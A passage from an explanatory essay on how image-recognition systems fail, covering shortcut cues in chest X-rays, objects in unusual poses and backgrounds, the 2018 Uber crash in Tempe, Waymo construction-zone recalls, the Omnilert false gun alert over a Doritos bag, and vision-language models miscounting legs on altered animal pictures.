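Recognising the hospital was the best available solution to the task the model was given. Its developers wanted it to detect pneumonia, but they trained it to predict the labels in a particular collection of X-rays, and the hospital was a very good predictor of those labels. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case, in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour but were smelling the paint. The rats had solved the maze, and the researchers were wrong to believe that it tested colour vision.

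The cue may be medically reasonable. DeGrave describes a system that judges a patient to be elderly and infers a higher risk of COVID-19. He says "the shortcut is not wrong per se", but a doctor would expect the answer to reflect signs of disease in the image. Doctors also consider how common an illness is among their patients. If a doctor knows that pneumonia is common on a ward and treats the model's answer as independent evidence, the doctor counts the same fact twice.

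A useful test is therefore whether the answer gives the doctor new information. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, so its answer partly repeated the surgeon's opinion. A classifier that relies on chest drains likewise finds patients whom somebody has already diagnosed.

There is some evidence that the networks could also learn the disease itself. The image generators in the COVID-19 study altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, and the pneumonia model trained on balanced hospitals did about equally well in Indiana, though an AUC of 0.73 is modest. DeGrave and colleagues suggest giving models a more specific task, such as scoring the severity of COVID-19 signs in an X-ray. A hospital's identity is less useful for that than for a yes-or-no label, but it still helps if one hospital's patients tend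 to be sicker.

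## Familiar objects in unusual positions and places

Collections of photographs contain regularities because people choose what to photograph and from where. *Objaverse* (2022) points out that few people would crouch behind a television to take its picture. A classifier trained on such collections therefore gets hardly any examples of the backs of televisions. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass. A classifier can do well on new photographs from the same collection and still fail when an ordinary object is upside down or somewhere unexpected.

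### Objects turned round

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Strike (with) a Pose* using 3D computer models, which they could turn to any angle. They bought about 100 models of vehicles and street objects and kept the 30 most realistic, each from a different ImageNet category. A program drew the objects on a plain background and passed the pictures to Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet that gets 77% of ImageNet photographs right. Inception-v3 recognised 83% of the pictures drawn from ordinary viewpoints, so the objects' artificial look does not explain its errors at unusual angles.

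When the program turned and moved the objects at random, Inception-v3 labelled the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time. It labelled one view of a fire truck "fireboat" with 98% confidence. Across all 30 objects, it used 990 of its 1,000 possible labels. Most of its wrong answers had low confidence, though, typically 21%, compared with 41% for right answers.

Small turns were often enough to cause an error. Alcorn and colleagues started from views that the network labeled correctly and changed one angle at a time. The smallest turn that produced a wrong label was typically between 8 and 10 degrees. Balls were much easier for the network, as one would expect of objects that look alike from every side.

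The 3% figure does not show how many of the network's errors people would avoid, because nobody asked people to name the same drawings. Some views, such as a bus seen from directly below, might puzzle people too. Many of the random positions put the object far from the camera, where it looks tiny, and the network's right answers came mostly from close views. Alcorn and colleagues write that many of the misclassified drawings are recognisable to people, but they also consider naming an object in any arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

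Other networks failed on the same drawings. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of a sample that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so choosing drawings that Inception-v3 had misclassified hardly raised its error rate. Its failures are therefore weak evidence that adversarial examples transfer between networks. Only 10% of AlexNet's wrong labels matched those of Inception-v3.

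Choosing test images because a network fails on them can also distort a comparison with people. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) picked half of its rotated objects because they had fooled one network, so it reports a separate comparison of people and networks on the other half.

Retraining on misclassified poses helped AlexNet recognize the objects used in the retraining, but this transferred poorly to other objects of the same kind, such as a different fire truck. Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses of their 30 objects to the network's training data, which cut its error rate on random poses of those objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. It still misclassified 89.2% of the poses of seven other 3D models from the same categories.

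### ObjectNet

Computer drawings leave some doubt about whether the problem also affects real photographs. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs of everyday objects such as chairs, teapots and T-shirts. They had people take the pictures at home and told them how to turn the object, where to put it and where to hold the camera. Of the 313 categories, 113 also occur in ImageNet, so researchers can test an ImageNet classifier on those without retraining it. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that accuracy dropped by about 40–45% from ImageNet to ObjectNet for the best classifiers of the time.

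Unusual positions may not account for all of this drop. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji objects that Barbu and colleagues ran the classifiers on whole, often cluttered scenes instead of on the object alone. If a photograph shows a teapot next to a lamp, the answer "lamp" counts as an error, although a person might give it too.

These figures come from classifiers trained on about a million ImageNet photographs. The vision-language models of 2026 learn from far larger and more varied collections, but it is unclear how much of the gap they have closed. *Objaverse* still found in 2022 that accuracy fell sharply when objects were shown from random directions. A high score on ObjectNet would now be hard to interpret, because its photographs have been public for years and a model trained on web images may have learned from them. The licence forbids using the photographs to tune a model and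 requires a red border on any posted online, but these rules only work if everybody complies.

### Backgrounds as cues

Surroundings can matter as much as position. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a picture of cows on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

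As with the hospital's identity in the X-rays, the background can outweigh the evidence from the object. Suppose a training set has equally many photographs of cows and dogs, but beaches are 20 times as common in the dog photographs. If the appearance of an animal on a beach favors "cow" by 10 to 1, the combined odds are 2 to 1 for "dog". A person would get much stronger evidence from the animal, perhaps 10,000 to 1, so the beach would not change the answer. The mistake therefore depends on how little evidence the classifier gets from the animal as well as on how much it relies on the background.

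Beery and colleagues measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The background at each site hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the view. They used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten sites, then tested it on images taken at those sites on other days and on images from nine new sites. The region and its species were the same throughout.

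| Images tested | Errors at familiar sites | Errors at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, counting a series as right if any frame is right | 5.5% | 12.1% |

Cropping out most of the background halved the errors at new sites but reduced those at familiar sites by a larger proportion, so the classifier still made more than twice as many errors at new sites as at familiar ones. If the background were the whole problem, cropping should have nearly closed this gap. Sites also differ in lighting and camera type, since some cameras use infrared at night and others use a white flash. The mix of species was similar at the two groups of sites, so it probably explains little of the gap.

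Some of these images are hard for people too, so not every error at a new site is one that people would avoid. The animal may be blurred, half hidden behind a bush or so close that only a flank is visible, and biologists often identify it from a clearer frame in the same series. Even so, a biologist who can recognise a coyote at one site is unlikely to make twice as many mistakes at the next.

*Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images* (2023) explains why models trained on web photographs need adapting for camera traps. People usually make the animal the focus of a photograph they post, whereas a camera trap records whatever passes. The paper also warns of shortcuts, such as recognising bats by the blur of their flight. Researchers still test models on Beery's images. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with pictures from the Serengeti to study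 how well models perform when the region changes.

### The crash in Tempe

Alcorn and colleagues chose vehicles and street objects because they had self-driving cars in mind. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no marked crossing. The public broadcaster KPBS (2019) names her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49.

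The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did in the last seconds. The software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that category and the object's recorded positions. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along it.

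Whenever an object's category changed, however, the software discarded its earlier positions. It also assumed that anything classified as "other" was standing still.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, as earlier positions were gone |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
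| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed Herzberg's category, it treated her as a new object with no record of earlier movement. When a category lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would move along the left lane, as vehicles and bicycles do. It planned to steer around her on the right 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

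The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even the correct classification might not have been enough. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from marked crossings. It could still use a person's movement to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

A person with a bicycle resembles two categories, so hesitating between them is not absurd. A human driver could brake without choosing one, because something was moving across the road towards the car's lane. Radar and lidar had detected Herzberg in good time, but the software failed to predict her path because Uber's engineers had made the prediction depend on a stable category.

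A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software took Herzberg for a stationary bicycle, would have left just enough time to stop. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was then about 50 metres from the point of impact. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its deceleration by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so a car travelling at 44.6 mph would need about 42 metres to stop.

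The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the crash within its braking limits. It then waited one second before braking, as designed. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, which are common when a system looks for rare events. The human operator was supposed to take over, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

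The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to supervise the car. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely checked the recordings.

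Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber should have expected people to cross the road away from marked crossings. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to watch for such people. After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for them, to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changed, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and avoided the collision. That version also classified Herzberg correctly, so the simulation does not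 show which of the changes would have been enough.

### Robotaxis in closed lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis have repeatedly driven into freeway lanes closed for construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers 3,871 vehicles. In six cases in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo cars passed signs for closed ramps and entered construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

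Waymo says its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. As in Tempe, only the first is an error of recognition. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo updated the software on all its driverless cars to improve on both points and to make a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*,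 that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action.

According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the ban will last until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo says that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no cars collided. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). One again concerned closed freeway lanes. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and *Waymo Issues Two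 Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles recalled at 4,488.

Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than comparable human drivers have and, as Potter notes, 95% fewer serious crashes.

### Error rate and error type

Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be worse at closed lanes, because an overall crash rate is a weighted average:

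overall rate = sum over all situations of (share of miles in that situation × crash rate in it)

Suppose people and driverless cars each drive 100 million miles, including 100,000 past lane closures. People have one crash per million miles everywhere. The driverless cars have 10 per million miles near closures and 0.17 elsewhere. These rates are invented to match an 82% reduction in total crashes.

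| | Crashes, people | Crashes, driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Near lane closures | 0.1 | 1 |
| Everywhere else | 99.9 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | 18 |

The driverless cars have 82% fewer crashes overall but ten times as many near road closures. The total is the more useful figure for a passenger who wants to cross town safely, but crashes near closures matter most to someone repairing the road.

Human drivers often crash because they are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. Driving software avoids these causes, so its errors can be rarer but stranger. They come largely from situations that its developers or training data did not cover well, but that people can often handle with general knowledge. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on while the lights were still flashing, a situation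 in which most drivers know that children may be about to cross.

People make some odd-looking errors too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop, and people also drive into floodwater. They drive into closed lanes as well, sometimes drunk and sometimes because they misread the cones. To find out whether Waymo's cars enter closed lanes more often than people do, one would have to count how often each passes a closure and how often each enters it.

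The 82% figure is based on injury crashes, so it also leaves out the cars that entered the closure near Burlingame, which drove into an active work zone but hurt nobody. Nor does the figure show whether errors occur together. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on 18 May, and every car with the same software may repeat it in the same situation. But shared software also meant that Waymo could update all its driverless cars in two weeks, which nobody could do with human drivers.

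Waymo's overall crash record is weak evidence about how safe its cars are on freeways, because most of its driverless miles so far have probably been on city streets. It began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles only in November 2025.

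## A school gun detector and a bag of Doritos

Uber's engineers delayed their test car's braking because they worried about false alarms. Software that searches school cameras for guns raises far more false alarms, because guns are so rare. On the evening of 20 October 2025, one such program raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was waiting for a ride with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had a bag of Doritos that his football coach had handed out. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the students and found no weapon.

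The program, Omnilert Gun Detect, checks footage from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like firearms. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the company's own monitoring staff first review likely guns and decide whether to alert the school system. The school system's safety officials then validate or cancel the alert, and only a validated alert should lead to a call to the police.

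Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police employee review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
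| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials. They allege that six police cars were at the school by 7:21, according to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn* (2026). They also allege that the principal later texted colleagues "It was a bag of chips", followed by laughing emojis. No court has tested these allegations, but WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026) reports that body-camera footage shows the drawn guns and the handcuffing. Allen said he had wondered whether the officers would kill him.

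### What set off the alert

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the report found that the software reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the bag of chips alone. His hand was near his hip and held an "unidentified item" that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews adds that the item's reflective surface played a part. Omnilert also blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. BABL AI's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Student's Bag of Chips for Weapon* quotes Allen describing his grip as "two hands and one finger out".

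These accounts fit together reasonably well. People hold guns in their hands, so a hand wrapped around something shiny is a cue for a gun, but also for a phone or a snack. A small, badly lit part of a video frame may not show much else to distinguish them.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning, according to The Baltimore Banner, that the software looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the X-ray classifiers had no input for "hospital" either and still recognised it. A dark object may also stand out differently against dark skin than against light skin. A proper test would compare false alerts per hour of footage for students with different skin colours; a single incident can't show whether the software is biased. Davis also doubts that the principal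 would have called the police about white teenagers, which is a question about people, not the software.

### What 90% confidence means

The complaint says that the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. It is tempting to read this as "nine times out of ten, there would have been a gun", but that is only correct if the software is calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if, for every confidence p,

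share of right answers among those given with confidence p = p

The score alone doesn't show whether this holds, since networks can give television static a score near 100%. A 90% score also doesn't mean that the software finds 90% of guns, or that 90% of its alerts are right.

Even a calibrated score can become badly wrong when the frequencies of the categories change, as they did for the skin-lesion app. Suppose a company tests a detector on equal numbers of guns and harmless objects, and nine in ten of the images that score 0.9 do show guns. The evidence in such an image therefore favours a gun by 9 to 1. Now suppose that in front of school cameras, harmless objects outnumber guns by 100,000 to 1. The odds become

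9/1 × 1/100,000 = 9/100,000

or about one chance in 11,000 that the object is a gun.

Engineers can recalibrate a finished model. A common method is to divide its raw numbers by a constant before the softmax, choosing the constant that gives the lowest loss on labelled images kept aside. In the malamute example, dividing 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 by two lowers the score for "husky" from 0.66 to 0.50, but "husky" stays in first place. The method also doesn't correct for how rare guns are, and a school district sees so few real guns that it can hardly check whether the recalibrated scores are right.

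For the same reason, better calibration would not have changed how the image of Allen's bag ranked against other images, even if it had lowered the score to 0.01%. A lower score might have changed what people did, though. I expect most principals would react differently to "one chance in 10,000" than to "90%".

### False alerts when guns are rare

The following figures are illustrative. A district has 7,000 cameras, and each raises one false alert every 1,000 days. Once a year, a real gun appears on camera and the software catches it. The number of false alerts per year is

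7,000 × 365 / 1,000 = 2,555

so there are 2,555 false alerts for each true one. Yet the software in this example is extremely accurate. If it checks one frame per second, each camera supplies 86.4 million frames in 1,000 days, and only one of them causes a false alert.

Better software helps, but it would have to be almost unbelievably good before most alerts were real:

| Time between false alerts on each camera | False alerts per year | Share of alerts that are real |
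|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 2,555 | 0.04% |
| 10,000 days | about 256 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 days | about 26 | 4% |
| 7,000 years | 1 | 50% |

Baltimore County's real figures are consistent with this. The school system counts over 7,000 cameras, while the inspector general counted 9,500. Matthews reports that the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software had flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the schools, and fewer than four required a call to the police.

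The complaint calculates from this a false-positive rate of more than 99%, which is a slight overstatement. Some alerts concerned replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, and an armed police officer in a corridor could trigger a correct alert that needs no response. Still, the figures make it very unlikely that the scores were calibrated for these cameras. In a calibrated system, the average score of the flagged objects equals the share that are guns. That share was probably far below 1%, but one score was allegedly 90%.

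Omnilert defends the large number of alerts. The company told reporters that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome", according to WCBM. This is a sensible policy for the first step. If p is the chance that an object is a gun, an alert is worthwhile when

p × cost of missing a gun > (1 − p) × cost of a false alert

Suppose missing a gun is 100,000 times as bad as making a reviewer look at a harmless picture. Alerting the reviewer is then worthwhile whenever p, the probability that the picture shows a gun, is above roughly one in 100,000. Sending armed officers towards an unarmed teenager does much more harm than an unnecessary review. If missing a gun is only ten times as bad as sending officers by mistake, p has to be above 1/11, or about 9%, to justify sending them. A picture with p between these two thresholds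 is therefore worth reviewing but doesn't justify a police response.

Raising the threshold would also make the detector miss more guns. Omnilert faces a separate lawsuit over a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, in which a 16-year-old student died. The complaint alleges that the software was running but failed to detect the gunman's weapon before the first shot.

### Would a person have made this mistake?

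News reports presented the Kenwood alert as an obvious blunder, and some evidence supports this. Three officials saw within two minutes that there was no gun. Bearing Arms' *What Happens When AI Thinks a Bag of Chips Is a Gun?* (2025) reports that police officers also thought the picture looked more like a bag, but they looked at it after the search, when they had already found the bag.

Other people who saw the alert did not stop it. *Four Black teenagers deserved safety… They were met with guns*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, summarises the complaint that the group's lawyers filed. It alleges that Omnilert's own reviewers missed the error and forwarded the image. The principal then enlarged the image and still reported it. If these people believed they saw a gun, the mistake is not a non-human error as Baeza-Yates and Estévez-Almenzar define it, because "gun" is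 among the answers people give.

However, neither group was answering exactly that question. A reviewer whose job is to forward anything that might be a gun can forward a picture while thinking it probably shows something else. The principal saw an image that a security system had already labelled as a threat, and people tend to trust such labels. The three officials who were right are also weak evidence. As with the face photographs, all three could be right even if the rate of human error were fairly high, and they may have conferred.

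One could settle this by mixing the frame with pictures of real guns and other objects and showing them to a hundred people who know nothing about the alert. I guess a fair number would hesitate over the frame and few would be 90% sure.

Omnilert's monitoring rejected 96% of flagged objects. Those flags are better evidence of errors that people would avoid, though a low threshold is meant to produce many of them.

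### How a cancelled alert reached the police

In theory, human review can make a detector with many false alerts usable. If company reviewers reject 96% of the 2,555 false alerts in the example, 102 remain. If school officials then reject 99% of those, the police get about one false report a year, which is as many as the real ones. This assumes that the two groups make independent mistakes, but in practice a picture that misleads one reviewer is more likely to mislead the next.

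At Kenwood the second group of reviewers correctly cancelled the alert, but the police came anyway. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. Most received it only for information, but any of them could act on it. The principal opened the text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation. The principal told investigators that they noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

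Extra recipients can undo much of the benefit of review. Suppose a dozen people receive each alert for information, and each has a 1% chance of acting on one that somebody has cancelled. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

With 102 alerts a year reaching the schools, that would produce about 12 false reports to the police instead of one.

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, train staff twice a year, and have them use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. Investigators could not confirm that staff had received training before the system went live, because the district had no attendance logs. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* describes another weakness identified in the report, which is that the school system loses control over the notifications once the police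 are involved. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators in November 2025.

The students' lawyers want stronger rules that would require dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, the dispatch system to record cancellations automatically, and officers to be told when a report came from an AI system. These measures seem more reliable than training because they still work when a principal is frightened and in a hurry. They also don't require better gun-detection software.

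Omnilert said at first that the process had worked as intended. In November 2026 it apologised to the students and said the incident should not have happened, but it also cited the quick cancellation as proof that human review matters. Davis Vanguard's *Gun-Toting Police Swarm, Handcuff Young Black Man* (2025) blames the people and institutions that built the arrangement, including the vendor and the school, rather than the technology. That is mostly right as an explanation of the handcuffing. But a system that produces hundreds of harmless alerts for each serious one depends on people handling all of them correctly, and a buyer should count that work as part of the product.

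### A Wi-Fi detector in Pennsylvania

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried Wi-AI, a weapon detector that uses Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry disturb the signals, and software looks for patterns associated with weapons. The detector is made by CurvePoint, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Reese (2025), in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*, counted Hempfield among 15 school districts expected to test it.

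By November 2026 the school had switched the detector off. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the detector had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but its superintendent said the result was "not near 95%". CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges" and stressed that the school was a test site, not an operational deployment.

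Reaching the target might not have helped much. If 95% accuracy means that 5% of unarmed students set off the detector, a school with 1,500 students would have 75 false alerts every morning. Accuracy is a poor target for rare events, because a detector that never raised an alert would be right about almost every student but would miss every gun. A school needs to know separately how many guns a detector misses and how many false alerts it raises per day.

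The software mistook a ring binder for a gun using only radio signals. A person given the same signals would probably do no better than guess, so the error isn't clearly a non-human one, even though nobody at the school door would make it. The signals from a binder's metal rings and a small pistol may overlap too much for any classifier to separate them reliably, in which case more training would not fix the problem. Omnilert's cameras, by contrast, record at least some of what a person would use to tell a bag from a gun.

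The two schools also introduced their detectors differently. Hempfield found the false alerts during a trial, will get a refund and still uses its walk-through detector. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that Baltimore County had connected Omnilert to cameras in all its schools within about a year and that, according to the complaint, the system is still running at Kenwood.

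## A dog with five legs

Nearly every dog in a photograph has four legs, so a vision-language model can usually give the right number without counting. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models count at all. They added a leg to pictures of 91 animals and asked five leading models how many legs each animal had. On average, the models were right 2.12% of the time. Like the cat with elephant skin, these pictures set two cues against each other, but here one cue is a fact the model has learned, the animal's usual number of legs.

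### From pixels to an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. It scores every token that could come next, much as a classifier scores its categories, and uses the scores to pick one. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

To let a language model handle pictures, engineers attach a second network called a vision encoder. It cuts the picture into small square patches, turns each patch's pixel values into a list of numbers and combines information from different patches. Another set of weights converts the results into image tokens, which have the same format as word tokens. The language model receives these with the question, and its attention heads control how much it draws on each token.

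The division of an image into tokens can be quite coarse. In Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that Zhang, Dong and colleagues examined in *BaseRSI* (2026), an image token normally covers a square about 32 pixels wide. A picture of 480 by 480 pixels then becomes 15 × 15 = 225 tokens, and a dog's leg ten pixels wide fills less than a third of a token's width.

The language model can answer without using the image tokens that cover the legs. It has learned from a lot of text that dogs have four legs, and the rest of the picture is enough to recognise a dog. "Four" is almost always right for ordinary pictures, so training does little to teach the model to count.

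### The altered pictures

Vo and colleagues had one AI model list well-known animals and another draw each animal from the side and then add a leg. They checked the pictures by hand and kept 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also used image generators to make the altered logos, which appeared on cars and shoes. When prompted for an Audi with five rings, the generator often drew the usual four. They used code to draw the flags, boards and grids.

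The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All of them correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures. The table gives their average results on the altered pictures, each shown at three sizes.

| Subject | Change | Images | Right answers | Wrong answers that matched the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 273 | 2.12% | 94.14% |
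| Logos | Different number of stripes, rings or points | 207 | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 120 | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 144 | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 84 | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Grids of dots or tally marks | One cell breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.44% | 43.45% |

The last column is a share of all answers. For the grids, the expectation came from the surrounding cells, since a model could not have learned these patterns from the web.

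The paper's headline average of 17.05% includes a seventh task, on optical illusions. That task used yes-or-no questions and left half of the pictures unaltered, and the models scored 51%, about the same as guessing. Without it, the average is 11.4%. The models averaged 2.12% on legs, but GPT-4.1 was right 9.52% of the time, o3 and o4-mini less than 1%, and the other two never.

The models did little better on yes-or-no questions than when they had to give a number. For questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", they answered correctly for about 25% of the altered pictures, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

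Telling the models to look carefully hardly helped. Telling them to ignore prior knowledge and rely only on what was visible raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 18.92%, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it to 19.75%. On the animals, telling them to locate each leg and then count the legs one by one raised accuracy only from 2.12% to 2.80%.

Vo and colleagues also tested 78 people, but only on the animals. After seeing an altered animal for two seconds, people counted the legs correctly 94% of the time and gave the usual number 5% of the time. With only a fifth of a second, they were right 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. People can make this mistake at a glance, but they rarely do when they have time to look. The models had no such time limit.

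### Expectation or too little detail

There are two plausible explanations. The model's expectation may override what the image tokens contain, or the tokens may contain too little detail to count the legs. A calculation like the one for the cow on the beach shows how the two are related. Suppose one dog in 10,000 has five legs, and the image tokens favour five legs over four by 100 to 1. The combined odds are

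1/10,000 × 100/1 = 1/100

so "four" is still the better answer by 100 to 1. A weaker expectation or stronger evidence from the picture could change that. Models do not explicitly calculate such odds, but the example shows why both explanations can be true of the same picture.

Models' wrong answers suggest that they rely on how many parts a thing usually has. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and had 16 models choose the right count from four numbers. The models were right on 91.6% of the normal pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones. The usual number was one of three wrong options for each altered picture, so it should have made up about a third of the errors if the models had just counted badly, but it made up 77%. People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on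 the altered ones, although these figures are majority votes of 25 people per picture, which hide individual mistakes.

Alzahrani and colleagues also blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the animal harder to recognise without adding any detail. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 percentage points, so recognising the animal causes some of the errors. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, presumably because the model could still recognise the parrot from the picture.

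Vo and colleagues tested whether the vision encoder of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, registers the extra leg. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy, so the output seems to contain the extra leg. The complete model was right only half the time, because it answered "4" for nearly every picture. However, the five-legged pictures had probably been through an extra round of editing, and the classifier may partly have recognised traces of it. The complete model also got only 66% right when distinguishing four plain rectangles from five, so the expectation that mammals have four legs cannot be its only problem.

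Models that mark each object before counting provide stronger evidence that these pictures contain enough detail for some models. Moondream-2B, which is tiny by current standards, returns a list of points, and the number of points is the count. It was right on 74% of the altered animals. Molmo-72B was right on 90% when it used its pointing ability. Both may also process pictures differently from other models in ways besides pointing.

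### More tokens for the legs

The best evidence that detail matters comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on Qwen3.8-27B. They halved the width of the patches and made the model process pictures at a higher resolution. For a picture of a three-legged bird, this raised the number of image tokens covering the legs from 16 to 280, and the model answered "three" in every run. For a five-legged wolf, the number rose from 36 to 910, and the model counted five legs every time.

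They also tested a counting procedure that includes an instruction to trust what is visible over the typical number. They altered 0.23% of the model's weights so that it behaves as if the procedure were in the prompt.

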